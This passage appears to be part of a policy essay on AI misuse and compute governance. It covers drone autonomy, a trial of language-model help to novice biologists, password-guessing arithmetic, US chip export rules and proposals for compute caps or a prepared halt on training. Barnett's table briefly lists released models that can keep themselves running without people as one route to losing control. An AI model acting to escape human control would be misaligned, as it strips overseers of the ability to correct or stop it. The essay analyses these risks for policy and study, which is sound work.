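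A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but it left unclear whether any had done so. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence said it had found a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer module for robots and industrial cameras, in a Russian attack drone called the V2U. It said the drone could search for targets on its own. The module's presence there despite sanctions suggests how hard it is to keep such parts from a determined state.

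Drones can also avoid jamming without better chips. Both armies in Ukraine fly drones connected to the pilot by a thin optical cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. Unlike a cable, autonomy could let one person launch dozens of drones without a pilot for each. At that scale, the attacker runs short of airframes and explosives rather than computing power. Defenders can put the same chips into interceptors, but the attacker chooses when and where to strike, and an interceptor has to be nearby at that moment.

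### Biology

AI could help someone misuse biology in two ways. A general language model can advise a person who lacks training, and a specialised model can help an expert design something new.

Specialised models vary widely in the computing they need. AlphaFold took far less to train than a large language model does. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion letters of genetic code, which implies around 2 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual rule of thumb. Even that is below the 10²⁵ threshold at which the European rules single out general-purpose models. The main argument for a separate, lower threshold for biological models is that a narrow model trained on genetic sequences can be very good at one dangerous task without being large. A 2023 American executive order, no longer in force, included such a threshold.

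One weakness of the argument is that such a threshold measures the size of a training run, which is a poor guide to what the model learned. Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other animals out of its training data, which may improve safety more than training with less computing power would. A model that proposes a design also still requires a competent user. RAND describes wide agreement that these tools require deep expertise, but adds that language-model agents may lower the barrier by operating the tools for people who can't.

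*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that research at the time on how much language models help beginners was immature and often speculative. Most of it tested knowledge, but a person can know how a procedure works and still fail to carry it out.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on that gap. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and language models (77). The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their filters for dangerous biological questions switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked without instruction or help on tasks that together resemble the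 process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 in the internet group, who had none (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, but so few people finished that the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with language models, relative to the internet group's, runs from about a quarter to more than two and a half times.

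Some of the secondary results favour the language models. In cell culture, the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the gap was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. The language-model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After the trial, they combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that success on a typical task increased 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Language models of that generation probably gave a small benefit and are unlikely to have given a large one.

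These beginners almost certainly had enough computing power. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day. If each answer was 1,000 tokens long, a participant's total use over 39 sessions would have cost about $7 at GPT-4.1's price. Participants who used more tokens were not significantly more likely to succeed in cell culture, although the estimate is imprecise. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, as one would expect if they mainly needed to see how someone's hands move.

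Some of the failures came from gaps in the models' knowledge rather than a lack of hands-on skill. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, mistakes that a better model would make less often. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compared AI agents with PhD biologists and found that the best agents matched or beat the biologists on well-documented technical procedures but had mixed results on work that called for creativity.

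Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports stronger effects than Hong's team found. According to AISI, novices with a language model were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as novices with only the internet. AISI also says its internal studies show that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. The result about plans does not contradict the trial, because writing a plan is easier than carrying it out, but the internal studies are somewhat at odds with it.

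For now, the limits seem to be partly the user's hands-on skill and partly the model's accuracy. Giving an individual attacker more chips would change neither. More computing power used for training would improve the accuracy, and eventually a model that guides the user step by step through a camera might make up for some of the missing practice. This is a much stronger reason to monitor how capable the available models are than to control the computers on which beginners run them. Defenders benefit from the same progress, since researchers use these tools to design vaccines and treatments, but a new vaccine also needs trials and factories, which take far longer than the computing.

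### Weapons simulation and password guessing

When the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, it cited military uses, including the development of weapons of mass destruction. A state that already has nuclear weapons can use a supercomputer to simulate how a warhead would behave without exploding one. Puri notes that American officials have since also cited threats from "both AI training and inference at scale."

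Nuclear weapons are a weak example of misuse that grows with computing power. The designers of the first atomic bombs worked with desk calculators and punched-card machines, and the hard part for a new nuclear state is still obtaining the uranium or plutonium. Computing power helps more with refining a design than with building a first bomb. Even for that, AI chips are not ideal, because they gain much of their speed by using numbers of 16 bits or fewer, while simulations of this kind have usually needed 64. Having its own supercomputer also does little to protect a country from a better warhead.

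Graphics processors are very good at guessing passwords, even without AI. A well-run website stores each password as a hash, a scrambled version that can't be directly turned back into the password. A thief who steals the hashes can scramble one guess after another and look for a match. Eight random characters from an ordinary keyboard allow 95⁸, or about 6.6 × 10¹⁵, combinations. A machine that tests 100 billion guesses a second can try them all in about 18 hours, and a machine ten times faster can do it in less than two hours.

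The website can prevent this by choosing a deliberately slow hash function. If the same machine can make only 10,000 guesses a second, it needs about 21,000 years. This adds little work for the website, which calculates one hash per login, while the thief has to calculate quadrillions. When chips become ten times faster, the site can make each hash take ten times as much computation. Some functions also require a lot of memory for each guess, which greatly reduces a graphics processor's advantage. These measures don't protect a user whose password is "123456", because the thief tries common passwords first. Still, this small change by the website does more to prevent password guessing than any limit on chips could.

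### The largest owners of computing power

Most discussion of misuse is about access spreading to people who should not have it. The performance effect raises the opposite worry, because the few governments and firms that can spend the most get new AI capabilities first.

Zero Energy shows how large that lead can be. GPT-6 Astra always succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, so an organisation with only the older model could not have matched one with the newer model at any price AISI tried. The developer can also use the version without safeguards, which the public cannot. A large owner can make many more attempts than others can. At $168 a run, 100,000 attempts would cost $16.8 million, a small sum for an intelligence service.

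Governments have misused computing on a large scale before. In 2019 Human Rights Watch examined an app used by police in Xinjiang, China, and the system behind it, which collected data on the population and flagged people for investigation for reasons such as unusually high electricity use. The case is also a reason not to overemphasize hardware. The system predates today's language models, and its power came from checkpoints, compulsory data collection and officers who could detain the people it flagged, which a government would not acquire by buying chips.

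There are other reasons to doubt that whoever owns the most computing power will do the most harm. On AISI's cyber tasks, a hundredfold larger budget amounts to fewer than seven doublings, and each doubling adds the same modest gain. Open models may catch up with the leading ones within months. A company also has employees who can object and courts that can punish it, though secrecy weakens both checks and a state may control its own courts. The tests establish that the owners of the best models could do serious damage, but they are not evidence that any owner intends to. Still, a rule that only keeps chips away from small buyers does nothing to reduce this risk, and may increase it by leaving fewer owners with the capability.

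The table sets out the answers for each kind of misuse.

| Kind of misuse | Is computing what the attacker lacks? | Does harm rise with the amount? | Does the same computing help the defender as much? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Partly: tokens are cheap, but running a large open model privately takes costly hardware | Yes across many targets, with diminishing returns on one | Often, if the defender monitors the network and patches quickly |
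| Mass surveillance | Yes for institutions that hold the data; outsiders lack the data | Yes, until false alarms overwhelm the staff | No |
| Drones | Partly: efficient small chips matter, large ones do not | Yes, until airframes and explosives run short | Partly, through interceptors |
| Biology: advice to beginners | No: they lack practical skill and accurate advice | Little for one user; better models may add more | Partly, but vaccines take longer than computing |
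| Biology: specialised design tools | Sometimes, for training; using them takes expertise | Uncertain | Partly, for the same reason |
| Weapons simulation | Rarely: a new nuclear state lacks the material | Somewhat, in refining designs | No |
| Password guessing | Yes, once the attacker has stolen the hashes | Yes, in direct proportion to speed | It hardly needs to: slower hashing costs little |
| Misuse by the largest owners | No: they have the most | Yes, especially in cyberattack and surveillance | Only if defenders have comparable models |

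## The case for restricting access to advanced chips

An attacker who needs a lot of computing power depends on advanced chips, which a handful of companies produce. Supporters of restriction want governments to control access while production is still this concentrated, and before anyone uses the chips to cause a catastrophe. Officials would decide who may buy the chips and keep track of them after the sale.

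### The nonproliferation argument

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) borrow the term "nonproliferation" from nuclear policy, where it means keeping weapons and their ingredients from spreading. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Their argument has five main premises.

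1. AI is a dual-use technology. A system that speeds up medical research can also help someone engineer a pathogen or break into the computers that run a power grid.
2. Terrorist groups and small pariah states, which they call "rogue actors", could use such systems for attacks that only great powers could mount before.
3. The threat of retaliation can restrain a superpower. With terrorists, governments have to limit what the attackers are able to do.
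4. Advanced AI depends on chips much as nuclear weapons depend on uranium, so states that control the chips can slow the spread of dangerous capabilities.
5. Terrorists with these capabilities would threaten every country, so even rival governments have a reason to cooperate against them.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that states should know reliably where high-end AI chips are and stop smugglers from supplying them to rogue actors. They call this compute security. Governments would control exports, monitor shipments and keep inventories, and the chips might report their location. Governments would also warn allies about suspicious shipments and check that owners had taken obsolete chips out of use. That check is sensible because a data-centre chip from 2017 can still be used to generate posts for a disinformation campaign.

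Controlling chips closes only one route to a dangerous model. An attacker could also steal the parameters of someone else's model, so Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to guard these as governments guard other secrets. An attacker could also open an account with an AI company and ask for help, so Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to detect and refuse malicious requests, as some firms that make DNA to order already screen for known pathogens. The measures depend on one another, because limits on chips do little against someone who already has the parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues say that open-weight models add to the risk.

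The comparison between chips and uranium is the weakest premise, because the computation needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, while the uranium needed for a bomb does not. The premise about new attackers has better support in hacking than in biology. AISI's agents have taken over whole simulated networks, but the beginners in the 2025 laboratory trial gained little from using language models.

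Supporters can argue for restrictions before the danger arrives. Chips stay in use for years, and a government can't easily recall them from another country. If officials refuse a sale this year and the fears prove groundless, they can allow it next year, although the buyer may have found another supplier by then. Collingridge preferred decisions that people can easily undo, which gives some support to refusing early.

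### Weighing misuse against legitimate use

Advanced chips have far more legitimate uses than harmful ones, so the possibility of misuse alone cannot justify restricting them. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell offer a test for when a restriction is justified. They describe misuse as a chain in which someone obtains a capability, causes harm with it and then faces the consequences. With faked sexual images, for example, a developer can stop its model from producing them, a social network can block them, and a court can punish the person who made them. Measures early in the chain tend to be blunter because they also take the capability away from legitimate users. Anderljung and Hazell call this the misuse-use tradeoff, and they prefer later measures wherever those are enough.

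They consider restrictions on a capability most justified when some or all of three conditions hold: the possible harm is especially serious, other measures do too little on their own, and the restriction can target misusers without burdening legitimate users much. They give US chip controls as an example of limiting the inputs to AI, and suggest that cloud companies could check who their customers are.

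A criminal gang that wanted to run a trillion-parameter open-weight model against hospital networks would need about thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A hospital that lost its computers in such an attack might have to turn emergency patients away. Other measures help but leave gaps. Many hospitals are slow to install security updates, the gang can strip the safeguards from a model it runs itself, and the police may be unable to reach it abroad.

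The gang is hard to single out because a university laboratory or a start-up may also want thirteen chips, and their orders would look the same. If the government refused all orders of this size, it would mostly hurt legitimate users. If it required cloud companies to check the identity of anyone renting that many chips, honest customers would lose some time and privacy, but the gang would need a front company or a stolen identity. The test therefore supports the identity check and counts against the ban.

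A ban on access to advanced chips is easier to defend if a gang would have to train the model itself. Training even a 70-billion-parameter model can take about three thousand chips for two months, and officials could question everyone who places an order that large while leaving ordinary buyers alone. But as compute efficiency rises, more ordinary firms will be able to afford the same training run, so a government would have to keep checking whether the ban still spares them.

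### American law in December 2026

The United States has controlled exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and exporters need a licence from the Commerce Department. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how the controls have grown unevenly since then. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

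A licence requirement restricts chip sales only as much as the government in office wants it to. In December 2025 the US administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

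Chinese companies could also use chips without owning any. An October 2023 rule barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not specify whether this covered renting time on the chips. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (The National Law Review, 2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became top importers of advanced AI chips, and that data centres there rented computing power to Chinese customers. American officials now maintain that the 2023 rule always prohibited this.

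The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security explicitly restricted such rentals in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A data centre that takes on such a customer later also needs a licence, even if someone else imported the chips. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain one. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt.

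The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company and the supplier files regular reports. The Bureau says these countries present an unusually high risk of diversion, which happens when chips sold legally in one place end up with forbidden users in another. The Bureau's press release is dated 15 November, though The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, dates the announcement about Southeast Asia to 17 November. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a licence requirement, with an exception for certain approved companies.

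The Bureau may not have the legal power to do all of this. It used to advise companies that its regulations did not cover computing power provided as a service, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. It had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it authority over rented computing. That bill had not become law when the Bureau issued the rule, so a company could argue in court that the Bureau exceeded its authority.

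The Chip Security Act deals with chips that go missing after a legal sale. It would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location of advanced AI chips sent abroad or monitor the stock. Chipmakers would have to tell the government if they had credible information that chips had reached forbidden users. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, by 42–0 according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*, though Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote.

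The version of the Chip Security Act that passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee required little of companies. It did not force them to add location tracking or a remote off switch, and it let existing security practices count towards compliance, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes a draft under which companies could choose between inspecting facilities, attesting to where the chips are, and having the chips send location signals. A dishonest company could give a false attestation, so the law's effect would depend heavily on which of these methods the Commerce Department accepted.

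The bill is close to becoming law. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, cites unnamed people who say that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

The same package includes two related bills. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which is one step beyond the H200. Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months, but Lau and colleagues, writing a few days earlier, describe it as permanent. The bill would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to such chips. The Match Act would press American allies to stop selling China advanced chipmaking equipment.

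Nvidia has begun to adopt tracking before Congress requires it. On 30 November it said that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products so that American officials can audit them. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the Chip Security Act's requirements "potentially infeasible". That objection is harder to defend now that Nvidia is imposing a similar requirement on some customers. However, the policy doesn't cover every foreign buyer, and Nvidia can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

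### A rival's cluster and a criminal's few chips

American lawmakers are mostly concerned with China, a different target from that of Hendrycks and colleagues. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chairman John Moolenaar welcomes the November rule because advanced chips are "not for sale to our foremost enemy". The Bureau of Industry and Security is also concerned about misuse, fearing that advanced models could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation, but it worries about misuse by governments and the companies that might serve them.

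In *Superintelligence Strategy*, great powers restrain one another mainly by threatening to sabotage any AI project that would let one of them dominate the rest. They could also cooperate on nonproliferation against terrorists. But the United States is using nonproliferation tools against China, which probably makes China less willing to share information about smuggled chips.

The two aims do overlap. Countries under an American arms embargo include Iran and North Korea, which are closer to what Hendrycks and colleagues mean by a small pariah state. A system that detects missing chips is also useful no matter who is buying from the smuggler.

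They differ on scale. With 80 gigabytes of memory each, 750 H100s could hold 57 copies of the gang's trillion-parameter model. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the cluster could also train a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens in less than eight months. The November limit on rented computing does not restrict a customer of that size. The table compares how the measures would affect a large Chinese company and the gang, assuming the gang operates from a country with no special restrictions.

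| Measure | Chinese company seeking thousands of chips | Criminal gang elsewhere seeking thirteen |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for sales to China | Stop the purchase unless officials approve it | No effect |
| Limit on rented computing | Stops large rentals without a licence | No effect |
| Licences for countries with a high risk of diversion | Make indirect purchases harder | Little effect unless the gang buys there |
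| Location tracking | Can reveal that chips have gone to China | Shows where the chips are, but not who is using them or why |
| Identity checks by cloud companies | Help to enforce the limit on rentals | Can expose the gang, unless it hides behind a front company |

The bills now before Congress would therefore do fairly little for someone who fears terrorists or criminals more than China. Identity checks on small rentals of computing power would do more against such groups, but they would still miss a group that bought second-hand chips.

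### What the smuggling cases show

In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, Asianet Newsable reports. An earlier indictment, in November 2025, concerned shipments through Thailand and Malaysia. The office of Senator Mike Rounds cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. In May the Senate passed his bill to reward informants with 10 to 30% of the fines that result from their information.

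On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List. American companies generally need a licence to export controlled goods to anyone on the list. Megaspeed says it obeys export law, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

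This evidence does not show how many chips smugglers have moved. Indictments are allegations and cover only the cases that investigators noticed, and politicians who cite them usually want stricter rules. Nvidia, which has the opposite interest, said in October that the diversion officials and journalists had found was negligible compared with the computing capacity China already has.

Both sides could be right, because leaks that matter little in the competition between the United States and China could matter a good deal for terrorism. If a chip costs $30,000, a billion dollars buys about 33,000 of them. That is less than 4% of the number the Commerce Department had approved for Chinese buyers by May, but it is enough for eleven of the three-thousand-chip clusters described above. Selling the gang thirteen chips would barely reduce a smuggler's stock.

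Smuggling also suggests that the controls have some effect, since nobody would risk prison for chips they could order legally. But the cases do not show how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls, or how much further their models would have advanced. A committee of the House of Representatives concluded that the Chinese company DeepSeek developed its model with restricted Nvidia chips. If so, the controls failed to stop at least one prominent developer, though they may have slowed it or raised its costs.

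### How much delay is worth

Critics object that restriction only postpones the problem, because an actor who cannot get enough chips today will need fewer of them later. Supporters can largely accept this objection. When the Commerce Department tightened its controls in December 2024, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs described their purpose as "delaying" China's development of advanced AI.

A rough calculation shows how much time a restriction might buy. Suppose that it multiplies the price an attacker pays for computing by *m*, for instance because smugglers charge a premium, and that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of *f* each year. An attacker with a fixed budget then has to wait an extra

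*t* = ln *m* / ln *f*

years. At the image classifier's rate, a factor of 3.8 a year, doubling the attacker's price buys about six months, and multiplying it by ten buys about 21 months. If only hardware were improving, with price-performance doubling every two years, the same doubling would buy two years. The faster algorithms improve, the less time a restriction on chips can buy.

As long as restriction keeps chip prices higher, it could delay attackers by the same amount of time for each new capability, and defenders could use that time to prepare. This calculation covers only attackers who train their own model. Higher chip prices may barely delay someone running a published or stolen model.

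Six months can help a software company repair flaws, but it is much less useful against a new pathogen, because a vaccine takes longer. Supporters agree with Toner that the time is wasted if nobody does the work.

The objection has less force against a rival state that wants to lead in AI. Such a state needs frontier models, so falling costs do not help it get around the restriction as they help a criminal. It can try to make its own chips, and export controls give it a stronger reason to do so. Supporters have anticipated this. The December 2024 controls were also meant to hold back China's chip industry, and the Match Act would go further by cutting off more of the equipment its factories need. This plan depends on allied governments giving up business their own companies want to keep. The Dutch equipment maker ASML, for example, still expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this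 year.

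## The case for caps and a prepared halt

Export controls restrict who can buy advanced chips, but they do not stop a company that already owns a hundred thousand of them from training any model it chooses. Some researchers want governments to prepare for that case by building the means to cap the computing that goes into AI models, or to halt the training of new ones, before deciding whether to use either.

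In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) asks whether governments will still be able to restrain further AI development if they one day see it as an unacceptable risk. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that regards human extinction as a possible result of advanced AI. His argument also addresses readers who see no reason for a halt today, since they might change their minds.

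### What a halt would involve

In the regime Barnett describes, governments prohibit any training run above a set amount of computation, but people can keep using existing models. To enforce the limit, governments gather all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, check what the chips are doing, and track new chips from the factory to those sites. They also restrict research that would let people train powerful models with less computing or outside the monitored sites. Each country lets its rivals confirm that it is complying.

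The rules concentrate on training because, by Barnett's figures, a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to watch every small cluster that could run it.

They also can't be sure they have deleted it. The parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips as well as saved versions from earlier stages. A developer could delete every copy and still be unable to prove this to a suspicious rival. Barnett concludes that governments need to act before anyone trains such a model.

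He defines "catastrophically dangerous" broadly to include models that could cause a catastrophe directly, models that could substantially help to build one that does, and models that someone could modify for either purpose. A model that mainly speeds up AI research would therefore count, so governments that accepted this definition would have to stop sooner than if they worried only about weapons.

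### How governments could lose the option

Barnett lists fifteen pathways by which restraint could become harder or impossible, in four groups, and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in controlling hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Owners defeating the monitoring of their chips |
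| Weaker limits on training | Better algorithms; new methods, including more computing per answer | Training spread over many small sites; failed restrictions on research | |
| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can keep itself running without people | | |
| Political obstacles | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Influence of AI companies; states refusing inspection; weak enforcement |

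All five of the pathways Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse involve knowledge or software, which people can copy. Chips are physical objects, so in principle inspectors can still find and collect them. Barnett is more pessimistic elsewhere in the paper, where he writes that a wide spread of AI hardware "might be effectively irreversible". Scale probably explains the difference, since a determined government could search a hundred hidden data centres but not a million homes.

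Several pathways make others worse. For example, if officials lose track of many chips, a better algorithm becomes more dangerous because the missing chips are more likely to be enough to train a powerful model. The more the public depends on AI, the more disruptive any halt becomes, which gives states another reason to refuse inspection.

Barnett makes five recommendations for now. Governments should locate existing AI chips and require new ones to have location verification. They should keep chip production concentrated in a few places, partly through export controls on manufacturing equipment. They should fund better methods of monitoring chip use, secure enough to withstand an attack by a state. They should track what AI models can do, through compulsory reports from developers, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps resident inspectors. Finally, the United States and China should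 start sharing information, such as the locations of their largest data centres.

Much of this overlaps with the case for restricting exports. The Chip Security Act's tracking requirement, for instance, would also help a government that later wanted to gather chips into monitored sites. Barnett describes the present burden as relatively small, which seems fair for reporting rules and research. It seems less fair for the part of his first recommendation that would have states limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and steer them towards renting. A clinic that wants to keep patient records on its own machines would lose that choice.

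A bigger weakness is that none of the five recommendations slows the improvement of algorithms, even though Barnett rates this as almost impossible to reverse. He reserves restrictions on research for the halt itself. Governments could therefore follow all his advice and still find, some years later, that a dangerous model needs far less of the hardware they have been tracking.

### A draft treaty

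Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose numbers for such a regime in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. All four authors work at MIRI, and Barnett is one of them, so the two papers are not independent. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. They want the halt to begin as soon as governments will agree to it and expect it to last until researchers know how to build such systems safely, which could take decades.

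| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers report it in advance, use only approved methods, and need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

The upper limit is low by current standards. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about six times as much computation as the limit allows, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed it by mid-2025. They set it low to leave a margin, because nobody can predict what a given amount of training will produce. The DNA model Evo 2, at around 2 × 10²⁴ operations, would also have exceeded the limit, though the draft allows exceptions for medicine and other uses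 that its technical body considers safe. AlphaFold's training would have fallen below the level at which monitoring begins.

Under a separate limit on hardware, each country would have 120 days to place every cluster above the limit in a declared site open to inspection. The limit is the computing speed of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast links between them or work together on one job. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Owners who had to move their chips could still use them remotely.

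The United States and China would jointly lead the agreement. The head of the technical body could tighten a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it. If inspectors could not determine what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

The draft also restricts research into faster and more efficient AI chips, and lets the two governments cap how many AI chips factories make each year. No other proposal discussed here targets hardware improvement as directly. The draft could slow progress outside AI, because some of the same manufacturing processes produce phone chips.

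### Counting chips or counting performance

The cluster limit is meant to make illegal training too slow to be worthwhile. The time a training run takes is

*t* = *C* / (*n* × *s* × *u*)

where *C* is the total computation, *n* the number of chips, *s* the speed of each and *u* the share of that speed the job really achieves. Take sixteen chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, close to the speed of an H100, at 40% use. They need about 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or five years, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues get two years for sixteen H100s, because they assume 50% use and shorter numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast.

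Suppose the law allows anyone to own sixteen chips. When chips become ten times faster, the same run takes six months, and when they become a hundred times faster, it takes eighteen days. The rule no longer prevents anything, even though nobody has broken or changed it.

A limit on total performance avoids this, because *n* × *s* stays fixed however fast the chips are. Scher and colleagues wrote their limit this way. If chips become ten times faster than the H100, an owner may keep only one outside the inspected sites, and the illegal run still takes years.

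A limit on performance would affect more owners as hardware gets cheaper. If price-performance keeps doubling every two years, hardware that cost $500,000 in 2025 will cost about $125,000 after four years and $31,000 after eight. A rule that once affected companies and laboratories would then reach small workshops and keen hobbyists. Officials could raise the limit to spare them, but each doubling of the permitted performance halves the time an illegal run takes. A performance limit therefore becomes too broad as hardware improves. This is easier to live with than a limit on the number of chips, which becomes too weak, because the performance limit at least keeps working while officials decide what to do about it. However, it does not address the falling amount of computation that a dangerous model requires.

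### Two other designs

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would prepare a short emergency cut in computing power instead of a lasting limit. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) is enthusiastic about technology in general and wants to speed up the kinds that help people defend themselves, but he also worries about superintelligent AI. Windows Central quotes his proposal for a "global soft pause button" on hardware, which would let the world cut its available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year in "wartime mode" could achieve as much as a hundred years of ordinary work.

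If a training run normally takes three months, a developer with a tenth of its computing power needs two and a half years, which is longer than the pause. With a hundredth, it needs 25 years. This assumes everyone loses the same share. If one company or army received most of what was left, it might continue almost as before, so somebody would have to decide who gets the remaining computing power.

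Unlike a fixed limit, a percentage cut also leaves more computing power running as hardware improves. Once the world has ten times today's computing power, a 90% cut would leave today's total running. Buterin's button would have to cut a larger percentage each year to leave the same amount running.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre prefers permanent caps. His *How to not build AGI* proposes a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total computation behind any AI model's output, and a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s on how fast a system runs. Companies would have to report anything above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. His limit on total computation is a thousand times higher than Scher and colleagues' limit on training. His speed limit equals about 100,000 H100s running at full capacity. He includes it because a system can also become more capable by computing more while it runs.

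Some of the details close obvious loopholes. If a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, for example, Aguirre counts the computation spent on both. Otherwise a company could transfer most of what an illegal model had learned to a new model that seemed to need very little training.

Aguirre intends these caps to prevent a runaway superintelligence, and he doubts they would stop AI powerful enough to disrupt society. He would add strict legal liability and, later, licences for systems that combine great capability, generality and independence. He concedes that as chips improve, a performance limit will cover smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually single GPUs.

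| | Scher and colleagues | Buterin | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the plan limits | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; uninspected clusters faster than 16 H100s | 90–99% of the world's computing power | 10²⁷ FLOP in total; 10²⁰ FLOP/s while running |
| Duration | Until superintelligence can be built safely | One to two years | Open-ended, with adjustable limits |
| Effect of faster chips | The cluster limit covers cheaper machines | The remainder becomes more powerful | The limits cover smaller clusters |

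### Acting without a warning sign

Barnett admits that governments will probably not notice when it becomes too late. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, how to predict a model's abilities before training it, or how to tell whether a model could set off dangerous development by itself. He therefore advises governments to act early.

This reasoning would have applied just as well ten years ago, so a government cannot use it to decide how much to spend this year. It also doesn't rule out that the point has already passed, in which case tracking chips would achieve much less than he hopes. His fourth recommendation would provide some of the missing evidence, but he doubts that existing tests are good enough to set a clear limit.

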